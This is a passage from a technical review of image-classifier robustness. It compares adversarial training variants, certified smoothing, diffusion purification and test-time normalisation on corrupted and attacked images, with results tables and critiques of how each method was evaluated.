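1. Run the network on the clean images and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and to the activations at each chosen layer.
2. At each layer, set the perturbation to a fixed length in the direction of that layer's gradient. The length is proportional to the number of values in the layer, and decreases with depth.
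3. Run the network again with all the perturbations added, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

A single gradient step only approximates the worst case, but it keeps training time to 1.8 hours. Kireev and colleagues chose the fixed lengths by experiment because the original LPIPS weights no longer apply.

| Training, ResNet-18 | Clean, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Clean, ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
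|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| AugMix with consistency loss, and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

RLAT beats ℓ2 training by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, and most of that lead comes from noise. On impulse noise, RLAT reached 79.6% and ℓ2 training reached 75.1%. On average across the twelve non-noise corruptions, RLAT reached 84.0% and ℓ2 training 83.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

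RLAT is more useful when added to other methods. It raised DeepAugment's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 85.3% to 87.8%, and that of AugMix with its consistency loss by about a point. AugMix with ℓ2 adversarial training reached 89.0%, so simpler attacks can provide part of that last gain. On ImageNet-100-C, adding RLAT to AugMix raised accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. Adding it to Adversarial Noise Training or to training on stylised images gained only 0.6 points.

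Kireev and colleagues tuned the radii for all these networks to maximise corruption accuracy. They note that the best radii for this purpose are noticeably smaller than those used for PAT as a defence. In their graphs, RLAT resists LPIPS attacks better than ℓ2 training or PAT does at similarly tuned radii, and it resists ℓ2 attacks much better than ordinary training does. But they give no exact numbers for these attacks and no result at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They demonstrate that layer perturbations can improve corruption accuracy. Whether RLAT can also produce useful robust accuracy at the standard radii is an open question.

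### AdvProp: separate statistics for attacked images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, wanted instead to use adversarial examples to raise accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. Plain adversarial training lowers this accuracy. At a radius of 4/255, it reduced the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized convolutional network, from 81.7% to 78.2%.

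They suspected that batch normalisation was partly to blame, because it rescales features with statistics from the whole batch, which works best when the images are alike. Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. After normalisation, the feature averages −0.7 on the clean images and +0.7 on the attacked ones, so it is not centred on 0 for either group.

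Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones. All the other weights are shared. In each training step, it does the following:

1. Run PGD on a clean batch, with the network using the auxiliary set.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main set and the loss on the attacked batch with the auxiliary set.
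3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, AdvProp discards the auxiliary set. At test time, every image goes through the main set, with the statistics of clean images.

Xie and colleagues trained eight sizes of EfficientNet with and without AdvProp, and kept the best result from radii between 1/255 and 4/255. mCE on ImageNet-C fell for every size, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. For EfficientNet-B7, the largest of the eight, it fell from 59.4% to 52.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. Clean accuracy improved most for the largest networks. Rusak and colleagues, by contrast, measured lower accuracy on ImageNet-C after plain adversarial training, but their networks also differed in architecture and training radius.

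On CIFAR-10-C, the separate statistics seem to matter less. In the comparison by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp reached 82.9%, and plain ℓ∞ training at a well-chosen radius reached 82.7%. AdvProp needed up to 50% more training time. Its average hides a different pattern of strengths, however:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | ℓ2 adversarial | RLAT | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 76.7% | 88.2% |
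| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Impulse noise | 51.4% | 75.1% | 79.6% | 71.8% |

AdvProp kept almost all of the ordinary network's accuracy on fog, where ℓ2 training lost 11 points, but it gained less than ℓ2 training on noise. Its accuracy averaged about 84.8% on the corruptions other than noise, a point higher than ℓ2 training's.

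The statistics used at test time probably explain this. With the main set of statistics, the network has trained only on clean images, so it can keep using the patterns that serve an ordinary network well in fog. The attacked images influence this version only through the shared weights. Noise probably shifts a network's features away from their clean averages, as attacks do, and AdvProp discards the layers adjusted to such shifts. Kireev and colleagues did not test this explanation. AdvProp's higher clean accuracy (94.7%, against 93.6% for ℓ2 training) also helps on mild corruptions. It was 0.4 points ahead of ℓ2 training at the lowest severity and 2.3 points behind at the highest.

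The same design makes AdvProp a doubtful defence. The network is trained to classify attacked images correctly only with the auxiliary set, which is not used at test time, so the objective does not directly require the final network to resist an attack. AdvProp uses attacks to improve accuracy on clean and corrupted images, and neither comparison includes its robust accuracy at the standard radii.

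### M-TLAT: blended images and honest labels

Another approach is to combine adversarial training with an augmentation that helps where it does harm. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, combined it with mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

x_mix = λ xᵢ + (1 − λ) xⱼ  and  y_mix = λ yᵢ + (1 − λ) yⱼ

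Their method, M-TLAT, then picks a target class at random and takes one FGSM step that makes the blend look more like that class to the network:

x_new = x_mix − ε × sign( gradient of L(x_mix, y_target) )

y_new = (1 − ε) y_mix + ε y_target

The label thus reflects both the blend and the attack. If the image is 70% dog and 30% cat, and an attack with radius ε = 0.02 pushes it towards "bird", the new label is 68.6% dog, 29.4% cat and 2% bird. Every training step also includes a blend without an attack. The radius varies at random up to 0.025, or 6.4/255.

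Laugros and colleagues give the target class a small share of the label because a targeted attack adds faint, easily changed patterns that predict that class. A label that ignores these patterns contradicts part of the image. Without mixup, a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes reached 69.4% clean accuracy with the new labels and 68.3% with the usual ones, compared with 73.3% for ordinary training. Spreading the same small share evenly over all classes gave 67.1%, so soft labels alone do not explain the benefit.

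The robustness score is again accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy. M-TLAT's clean accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. The next table also includes interpolated adversarial training (IAT), an earlier method that combines mixup with attacks but does not use the target labels. All attacks have an ℓ∞ radius of 0.04.

| Robustness score, ResNet-50 | Ordinary | IAT | Targeted labels only | M-TLAT |
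|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Frost | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| JPEG compression | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Attack computed on another network | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| PGD towards any wrong class | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Targeted adversarial training and mixup compensate for each other's weaknesses. Adversarial training alone greatly reduced robustness to fog and contrast changes, which mixup improved. Mixup alone reduced robustness to JPEG compression and pixelation, which adversarial training improved. Mixup weakens the contrast of each picture and lays another over it, so it may prepare a network for fog in a way that pixel attacks cannot. Combining the two methods raised scores on all 19 corruptions tested (the 15 from ImageNet-C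 plus occlusion, colour shifts, translation and rotation), though some gains were tiny, such as from 0.78 to 0.79 on translation.

M-TLAT's results under attack are much weaker than they first appear. A score of 0.08 under ordinary PGD corresponds to about 6% accuracy. The attack's radius of 0.04 (about 10/255) is two and a half times the usual 4/255 on ImageNet, so accuracy at 4/255 could be a good deal higher. But the attack had only ten steps, and Laugros and colleagues acknowledge that training with FGSM is a poor defence against attacks with many steps. They suggest training with a many-step attack instead, which would take longer. M-TLAT also scored 1.00 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, an optimisation method for finding ℓ2 perturbations. Since PGD fooled the same network on most images, this perfect score may be due to a poor run of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which had only 40 steps.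 As tested, M-TLAT mainly improves corruption accuracy, though it also blocks some weaker attacks.

### Training on the amplitudes of an attack

In *Exploiting Frequency Spectrum of Adversarial Images for General Robustness*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2023) change the attacked images. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Phases carry most of the information about outlines and their positions.

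Tan and colleagues showed how much a network can learn from phase by giving every CIFAR-10 training image the amplitudes of another, randomly chosen image. A ResNet-50 trained on these images labelled 92.7% of clean test images correctly when the training labels came from the images that supplied the phases, but only 51.7% when they came from the images that supplied the amplitudes.

Their method, Adversarial Amplitude Swap, encourages a network to rely on phase while it trains against attacks:

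1. Use ten steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255 to attack the current network.
2. Compute the amplitudes and phases of the clean and the attacked image.
3. Combine the attacked image's amplitudes with the clean image's phases, and transform the result back into a picture.
4. Train on this picture with the original label.

The reverse combination, with clean amplitudes and attacked phases, is also possible.

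| Training, ResNet-50 | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 85.2% | – | 0.0% |
| Attacked images | 82.8% | 78.9% | 60.0% | 44.4% |
| Attacked phases | 87.4% | 83.8% | 72.0% | 46.3% |
| Attacked amplitudes | 89.1% | 85.7% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| Attacked images and clean images | 84.7% | 80.8% | 61.4% | 54.3% |
| Attacked amplitudes and clean images | 89.3% | 85.7% | 74.3% | 60.4% |

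Unlike RLAT and AdvProp, this method has results for both corruption accuracy and accuracy under attack on the same network, at a standard perturbation radius. Compared with plain adversarial training, using attacked amplitudes raised clean accuracy, corruption accuracy and accuracy under PGD by about six points each. Accuracy on fog rose from 71% to 81.7%, and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst corruptions shrank from 11.7 points to 6.5.

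Compared with ordinary training, however, corruption accuracy rose by only half a point. The method mostly removes the damage that attacks at 8/255 do to corruption accuracy. Swapping amplitudes between clean images, without any attack, gave a higher corruption accuracy of 87.4%, but accuracy under PGD was less than 2%. The ordinary network's 85.2% is about ten points higher than other groups report for similar networks on CIFAR-10-C, so these scores can't safely be compared with those of Kireev and colleagues.

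The 60.4% accuracy under PGD may also be too high. The main results come from one-step FGSM and twenty-step PGD, not from AutoAttack. Accuracy was 14 points lower under PGD than under FGSM, twice the drop for training on attacked and clean images, so stronger attacks might cause many more errors.

The baseline may also be weak. Late in adversarial training, accuracy under attack on new images often falls, a problem called robust overfitting. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) measured 52.1% under PGD for a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 at its best point and 44.9% at the end of training. The baseline of Tan and colleagues, at 44.4%, is close to the overfitted network. They show that amplitude swapping prevents this decline, but stopping training earlier can recover much of the same accuracy.

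Amplitude swapping makes the attacked images much less harmful. An ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images but only 37.8% of those with attacked amplitudes and clean phases. Swapping seems to do more than weaken the attack, though, because a smaller radius would normally reduce robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas accuracy under PGD rose. If the rise also held under AutoAttack, amplitude swapping would be the strongest evidence among these methods that one change can improve both kinds of robustness.

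### A better recipe at two different radii

Some gains need no new kind of attack. Liu keeps ordinary ℓ∞ attacks and changes the rest of the training procedure, which he calls SimpleAT. The learning rate rises and falls once over the whole run, the augmentation erases random patches of each image, and the final network averages the weights from different points in training. The usual cross-entropy loss gives way to a squared one:

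L = k × ( f_y − M )² + sum over the other classes j of f_j²

This loss pulls the correct class's raw score, f_y, towards a fixed target M and all other scores towards zero. The constant k sets the weight of the correct class. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as the network grows more confident in the correct class.

A ResNet-18 had 41.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255 at the end of plain adversarial training. The recipe raised this to 52.3%, with 85.3% accuracy on clean images. Plain training with early stopping reached 47.9%, so more than half of the gain comes from avoiding robust overfitting. A larger network reached 56.0%, with 89.8% on clean images.

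For CIFAR-10-C, Liu trained a separate ResNet-18 at 2/255. It correctly labelled 94.0% of clean images and 87.2% of corrupted ones, compared with 84.1% of corrupted images for RLAT. The comparison favours SimpleAT because its standard augmentation package also changes colours and shapes, while Kireev and colleagues used only flips and crops for RLAT on its own. The 87.2% and the 52.3% come from two networks trained at different radii, so they are not evidence that either network is robust to both corruptions and attacks at 8/255.

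## Can defences applied at test time cover both kinds of perturbation?

Three defences applied at test time each help with at least one kind of perturbation, but there is no good evidence that any of them handles both at the usual attack radii. Randomized smoothing labels many noisy copies of an image and proves that no attack within a certain distance can change the majority label. Its guarantees shrink on foggy and low-contrast images. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and removes it before classification, but the best-known purifier makes classifiers perform worse on ImageNet-C. The third method, which needs less computation, recalculates the network's normalisation statistics from the test images.

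### A guarantee from noisy copies

In randomized smoothing, a base classifier f labels many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + noise) = c )

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the image to change this label. If f gives the majority label to at least a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then g's label is the same everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

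R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 0.58.

The proof uses the half-space formula. An attack δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. This shift does the most harm to a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, among all classifiers that give the majority label to a share p of the original cloud. That boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image, so a shorter shift leaves more than half of the cloud on the correct side. Any other classifier does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumptions about f, which can be a neural network of any size. The theorem is also tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 ball from p alone.

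If the noisy copies without the majority label are spread over several other labels, a more general formula gives a larger radius. It replaces Φ⁻¹(p) with half the difference between Φ⁻¹(p) and Φ⁻¹(q), where q is the share of the second most common label. If p is 60% and q is 10%, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.19 instead of 0.06.

For a neural network, we have to estimate p by sampling, which makes certification slow. If we sample 1,000 noisy copies and f gives them all the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, all given the same label, the radius rises only to 0.95. Covering every ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, which would require an error rate under noise of about two in a trillion.

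More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report the following results for ImageNet, using the best σ for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Correct and certified at this radius | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

At the usual ImageNet radius of 3, the guarantee covers only 12% of images. An ℓ2 ball of that radius also contains only those ℓ∞ attacks that change each pixel value by up to about 2/255, half the usual limit. But these percentages are lower bounds, and a smoothed classifier may resist many attacks that the guarantee doesn't cover.

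### Certified radii on corrupted images

Most corruptions are too large for such a certificate to cover, since nearly all of those in CIFAR-10-C have an average ℓ2 length above 0.58. A certificate for the clean image therefore doesn't guarantee the right label once fog is added. A new certificate for the foggy image would only guarantee that a small further change won't alter the label, which may already be wrong.

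Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured these new certificates by their average radius, counting the radius as zero for every image the smoothed classifier got wrong. This average can fall because the classifier makes more mistakes or because its certificates get smaller, so it is not the same as certified accuracy. The test covers both kinds of perturbation in one image, since the image is corrupted first and the certificate then covers an attack on the corrupted image.

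Sun and colleagues divided the 15 corruptions into three groups of five by their frequency spectra. The high-frequency group contains pixelation, JPEG compression and the three types of noise. The middle group contains elastic distortion and the four types of blur, and the low-frequency group contains brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow.

With ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10, the average radius was 0.461 on clean images. It was 6% lower on high-frequency corruptions, 23% lower on mid-frequency ones and 35% lower on low-frequency ones. On ImageNet, the corresponding reductions were 36%, 62% and 74%. Two more elaborate training methods, SmoothAdv and MACER, gave larger radii on clean CIFAR-10 images but had the same weakness on low-frequency corruptions.

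This pattern is to be expected, because the base classifier trains on noisy images, which can also lower ordinary accuracy on fog and low contrast. Sun and colleagues also drew Fourier heat maps of the average radius on CIFAR-10, using waves with an ℓ2 length of 4. For all three training methods, the radius stayed below 0.3 at low and middle frequencies. High accuracy on all three groups of corruptions is possible, since other networks trained for robustness, without certificates, achieved it.

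### How FourierMix changes the training images

Gaussian noise mainly disturbs fine detail, so Sun and colleagues designed FourierMix to change every frequency in each training image in proportion to that frequency's strength.

1. Take the Fourier transform of the image and multiply every amplitude by a random factor near 1.
2. Add a small random number to every phase. A limit on these numbers protects the object's outlines.
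3. Transform the result back into a picture, and blend it with a copy of the original that has undergone a random geometric transformation.
4. Make three such blends, average them with random weights and mix in the original, as AugMix does.

Training still needs Gaussian noise, because the smoothed classifier will label noisy copies of images. Sun and colleagues therefore add noise to both the original images and their FourierMix versions, and train with a two-level consistency loss. One level penalises disagreement between noisy copies of the same image, and the other between the original and its FourierMix versions.

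| Average certified radius | Clean | High frequencies | Middle | Low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and consistency loss | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix and two-level loss | 0.520 | 0.497 | 0.444 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10, FourierMix and two-level loss | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
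| ImageNet, noise and consistency loss | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, FourierMix and consistency loss | 0.751 | 0.564 | 0.389 | 0.242 |

(The CIFAR-10 networks used σ = 0.25 and the ImageNet networks σ = 0.5.)

FourierMix with the two-level loss raised the average radius over all CIFAR-10 corruptions by 27%, from 0.363 to 0.460. But a consistency loss between noisy copies achieved more than three quarters of that gain without FourierMix, reaching 0.439. FourierMix itself helps mainly at low frequencies. On ImageNet, it raised the average radius over all corruptions only from 0.395 to 0.399.

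FourierMix seems to reduce the bias against low frequencies only modestly, although Sun and colleagues write that it helps to eliminate this bias. On CIFAR-10, the gap in radius between clean images and those with low-frequency corruptions narrowed only from 0.160 to 0.151, because the radius on clean images also grew. As a share of the clean radius, the gap fell from 35% to 28%, and on ImageNet from 74% to 68%. FourierMix therefore makes smoothed classifiers better overall without removing their particular weakness in fog and low contrast.

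### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, it sees images with different amounts of Gaussian noise and learns to estimate the noise in each. It can then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use such a model to clean attacked images. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

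1. Add noise to the image x, up to a chosen time t* between 0 and 1: x(t*) = √α x + √(1 − α) × noise. The factor α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing the noise in small steps.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The classifier needs no retraining, and the diffusion model does not train on attacks.

Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, which is equivalent to adding noise of σ = 0.17 to pixel values between 0 and 1. This noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 9.4, more than five times that of the longest ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. On ImageNet they used t* = 0.15, or noise of about σ = 0.26. The noise must be large enough to remove the attack without also destroying the object.

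The DiffPure paper proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise is added, but not that they become nearly the same. Suppose an attack changes every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, and DiffPure then adds its usual noise. An ideal observer who knew both the clean image and the perturbation could still tell the noisy clean image from the noisy attacked one more than 999,999 times in a million. DiffPure's success therefore depends on how the diffusion model treats the remaining traces of the attack.

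In its first evaluation, on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure reached 67.8% on clean images and 40.9% under attack at 4/255. To save time, Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 images.

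### How better gradients changed the results

DiffPure is hard to attack properly. Denoising takes many steps, and ordinary backpropagation through all of them needs too much memory. The noise also differs on every run, so a perturbation that succeeds once may fail the next time. Attackers average the gradient over several runs to handle this randomness, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

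Nie and colleagues saved memory by computing gradients with the adjoint method, which reconstructs the denoising process by solving another equation instead of storing every step. The gradients are exact in theory, but their accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that this method made DiffPure look much stronger than it was. They instead backpropagated through a shorter denoising process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. Their PGD attack used 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 runs.

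The two papers together give six results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the same radius of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy with DiffPure |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack computed on the classifier without DiffPure | 89.6% |
| EOT, treating purification as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients | 81.4% |
| PGD and EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack, gradients through the shorter process | 63.6% |
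| PGD and EOT, gradients through the shorter process | 46.8% |

An attack that ignores the purifier has almost no effect, but one that computes good gradients through it defeats it on more than half of the images. The remaining accuracy is well below that of the best adversarially trained networks. AutoAttack is also weaker against the purifier than a well-designed PGD attack, which supports RobustBench's decision to exclude defences with randomness or long internal loops.

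Other test-time defences did worse. A diffusion purifier called GDMP dropped from 75.6% to 24.1%, and DISCO, which uses a different kind of image model, dropped from 47.2% to zero. But DiffPure's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks at the usual radius of 0.5 was 79.5% in the new test, close to the 78.6% that Nie and colleagues had reported, so the correction mainly affects the ℓ∞ result.

When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger, but some of the difference may arise because the attacks worked poorly against a randomised defence.

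Later papers use the lower figure or suggest that it may still be too high. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the improved attacks on DiffPure were insufficient, partly because the shorter process gives only approximate gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 46.84% as the revised estimate, and *NADD* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, repeats the warning about adjoint gradients.

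The same problem affects newer defences for CLIP, a network that matches images with text. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its attacks on CLIP without the defence and describes this as the standard test in the field. DiffPure's drop from 89.6% to 46.8% shows how much such a test can miss. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a method that compares an image with altered copies and corrects CLIP's internal features when the differences point in similar directions. The paper tests this method more strictly, using attacks with full access to the defence, including the threshold that triggers a correction.

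### Purifying corrupted images

A diffusion model that can remove an attack might also remove noise or blur. In *Back to the Source*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried DiffPure on ImageNet-C and found that it lowered accuracy. They then designed diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), a variant for corruptions.

Corruptions need a different balance from attacks. Severe ones change an image so much that a purifier has to add a lot of noise to cover them, and it may then reconstruct a different object. DDA tries to avoid this by using the input as a guide:

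1. Add noise to the corrupted image, as in DiffPure.
2. After each denoising step, estimate what the finished picture will look like. Shrink and re-enlarge both this estimate and the input, which leaves only their broad patterns.
3. Adjust the picture to bring the two sets of broad patterns closer together, then continue denoising.
4. Classify both the finished picture and the original input, and average the two sets of class probabilities.

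All results below are for the highest severity, so they are lower than averages over all five severities. Swin-T is a transformer, and ConvNeXt-B is a large, modern convolutional network.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-C, severity 5 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.7% | 33.1% | 45.6% |
| DiffPure | 16.8% | 24.8% | 32.7% |
| DDA without averaging | 28.4% | 34.6% | 42.8% |
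| DDA | 29.7% | 40.0% | 49.4% |

DiffPure lowers accuracy most for the most accurate classifier. DDA raises the accuracy of all three classifiers, but it helps ConvNeXt-B only because of the averaging in step 4. On a second set of ten corruptions, chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.8% to 29.4% but lowered Swin-T's from 44.2% to 43.8%.

The frequency of the corruption again matters. DDA works well on Gaussian noise, impulse noise and JPEG compression, but its diffusion step fails on fog, frost and changes in brightness. The guidance probably contributes, because it preserves the input's broad patterns, including fog. Gao and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the diffusion model was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, some of which may contain fog, so it can reproduce fog as a normal part of a scene. Nie and colleagues likewise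 acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions of colour.

No single strength of guidance suits every corruption. Without averaging, guidance raised ResNet-50's accuracy on shot noise from 19.5% to 48.7%, but lowered it on glass blur from 13.9% to 12.0%. When the guide kept only coarser patterns, accuracy rose to 19.7% on glass blur but fell to 40.4% on shot noise.

Both purifiers, as tested, are too slow to process images from a vehicle's camera in real time. On the same graphics card, DiffPure took 31.7 seconds per ImageNet image and DDA took 13.5. A faster sampling method cut DDA's time to 2.4 seconds but lowered its accuracy with ResNet-50 to 27.0%. Nie and colleagues measured 17 seconds for DiffPure on a faster card, about 276 times as long as classification alone.

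Gao and colleagues did not test DDA under attack, and its design may make it vulnerable. The guidance could preserve the low-frequency part of a perturbation. The averaging protects DDA from its own failures in fog, but it may also make DDA easier to attack because it includes the classifier's prediction on the original input, which an attacker can control. Suppose an attack makes the classifier 99.9% sure of a wrong label on the original input, while the classifier gives the correct label 90% on the purified image. The wrong label then averages at least 49.95% and the correct label at most 45.05%, so the attack succeeds even though purification worked.

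### Recalculating normalisation statistics

At test time, a batch normalisation layer normally rescales features with means and standard deviations saved from training. Corruptions change the features, so these values may no longer fit. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, estimate new ones from the test images, which need no labels. To avoid relying on a small batch, they mix the new statistics with the old:

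μ = ( N μ_train + n μ_test ) / ( N + n )

Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how much weight the training statistics get. The variance follows the same rule. If a feature averages 0 in training and 2 in fog, and N is 16, then a batch of 64 foggy images gives a mean of 1.6, while a single image gives 0.12. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) studies a similar method, developed at about the same time.

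Low contrast shows why recalculating the normalisation statistics from the test batch can work. Many filters in a network's first layer respond only to differences between neighbouring pixels, so if every image has a tenth of its usual contrast, the outputs of these filters also shrink to a tenth. The saved standard deviation is then ten times too large, and dividing by it leaves later layers with a very weak signal. A standard deviation calculated entirely from the low-contrast batch is ten times smaller, so dividing by it restores the usual signal. Unlike purification, this method needs no second network and takes little extra time.

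The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the images have changed but the relationship between image and label has not. *Test-time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (2021) sets out this condition formally. The method also needs a batch with many images, a normal mix of classes and roughly the same corruption throughout. If every image shows a dog, the new statistics partly describe dogs, and normalisation may remove features that identify them.

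Gao and colleagues tested Tent, a related method that also adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, and found that its accuracy depended heavily on the batch. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, Tent raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 37.8% with shuffled batches of 64 images, eight points more than DDA. Accuracy was only 11.4% with one image at a time, and 10.4% when the batches of 64 were sorted by class. When all 15 corruptions were mixed, recalculating the batch statistics alone gave 10.3%. A car's camera may supply suitable batches during an hour of driving through fog, but a website that receives unrelated photographs probably won't. Many recent networks, including most transformers, have no batch normalisation layers.

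In 2021, Nandy and colleagues applied the same recalculation to adversarially trained networks. These networks lose a lot of accuracy on fog and contrast, and new statistics might recover some of it without retraining. But the recalculation also changes the network, so its robust accuracy has to be measured again with attacks that account for the new statistics. The label predicted for each image now also depends on the other images in its batch. An attacker who can insert images into the test data can exploit this, as *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) demonstrates for test-time adaptation.

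## What do benchmarks that score both kinds of robustness show?

Papers that propose a defence usually test only a handful of networks, and many leave out either corruption accuracy or robust accuracy at a standard radius. Benchmarks fill some of these gaps by running the same tests on many networks. On ImageNet, adversarial training makes nearly every architecture less accurate on corrupted images. But the best adversarially trained networks are still more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images, on corrupted images and under attack. On CIFAR-10, one public network correctly labels 88% of corrupted images and 82% of images under attack at the usual ℓ2 radius.

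### The same architecture with and without adversarial training

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models on ten sets of images and against eight attacks. Its benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers convolutional networks and transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Some of the models had only ordinary training. Others had first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images, or had learned from unlabeled images. Another group had adversarial training, mostly at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 with three PGD steps per image.

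One earlier comparison had found transformers more robust to attacks than convolutional networks, and another had found no difference. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to different perturbation limits, so they wanted more than one score per attack. ARES-Bench searches for the smallest radius at which an attack succeeds on each image, then plots accuracy against radius. The curves for two models can cross. A ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 had lower robust accuracy at 4/255 than one trained at 4/255 (41.0% versus 46.7%), but higher robust accuracy at 8/255.

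For eleven architectures, the benchmark includes both an ordinary network and one that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained. Robust accuracy in the next table is for the adversarially trained network, under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 random images.

| Architecture | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | mCE, ordinary | mCE, adversarial | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 84.7% | 34.1% |
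| ResNet-101 | 77.3% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 79.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 75.6% | 46.7% |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 81.5% | 70.1% | 59.6% | 81.5% | 39.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2% | 76.1% | 49.5% | 63.5% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 77.1% | 46.8% | 61.2% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3% | 78.1% | 44.6% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
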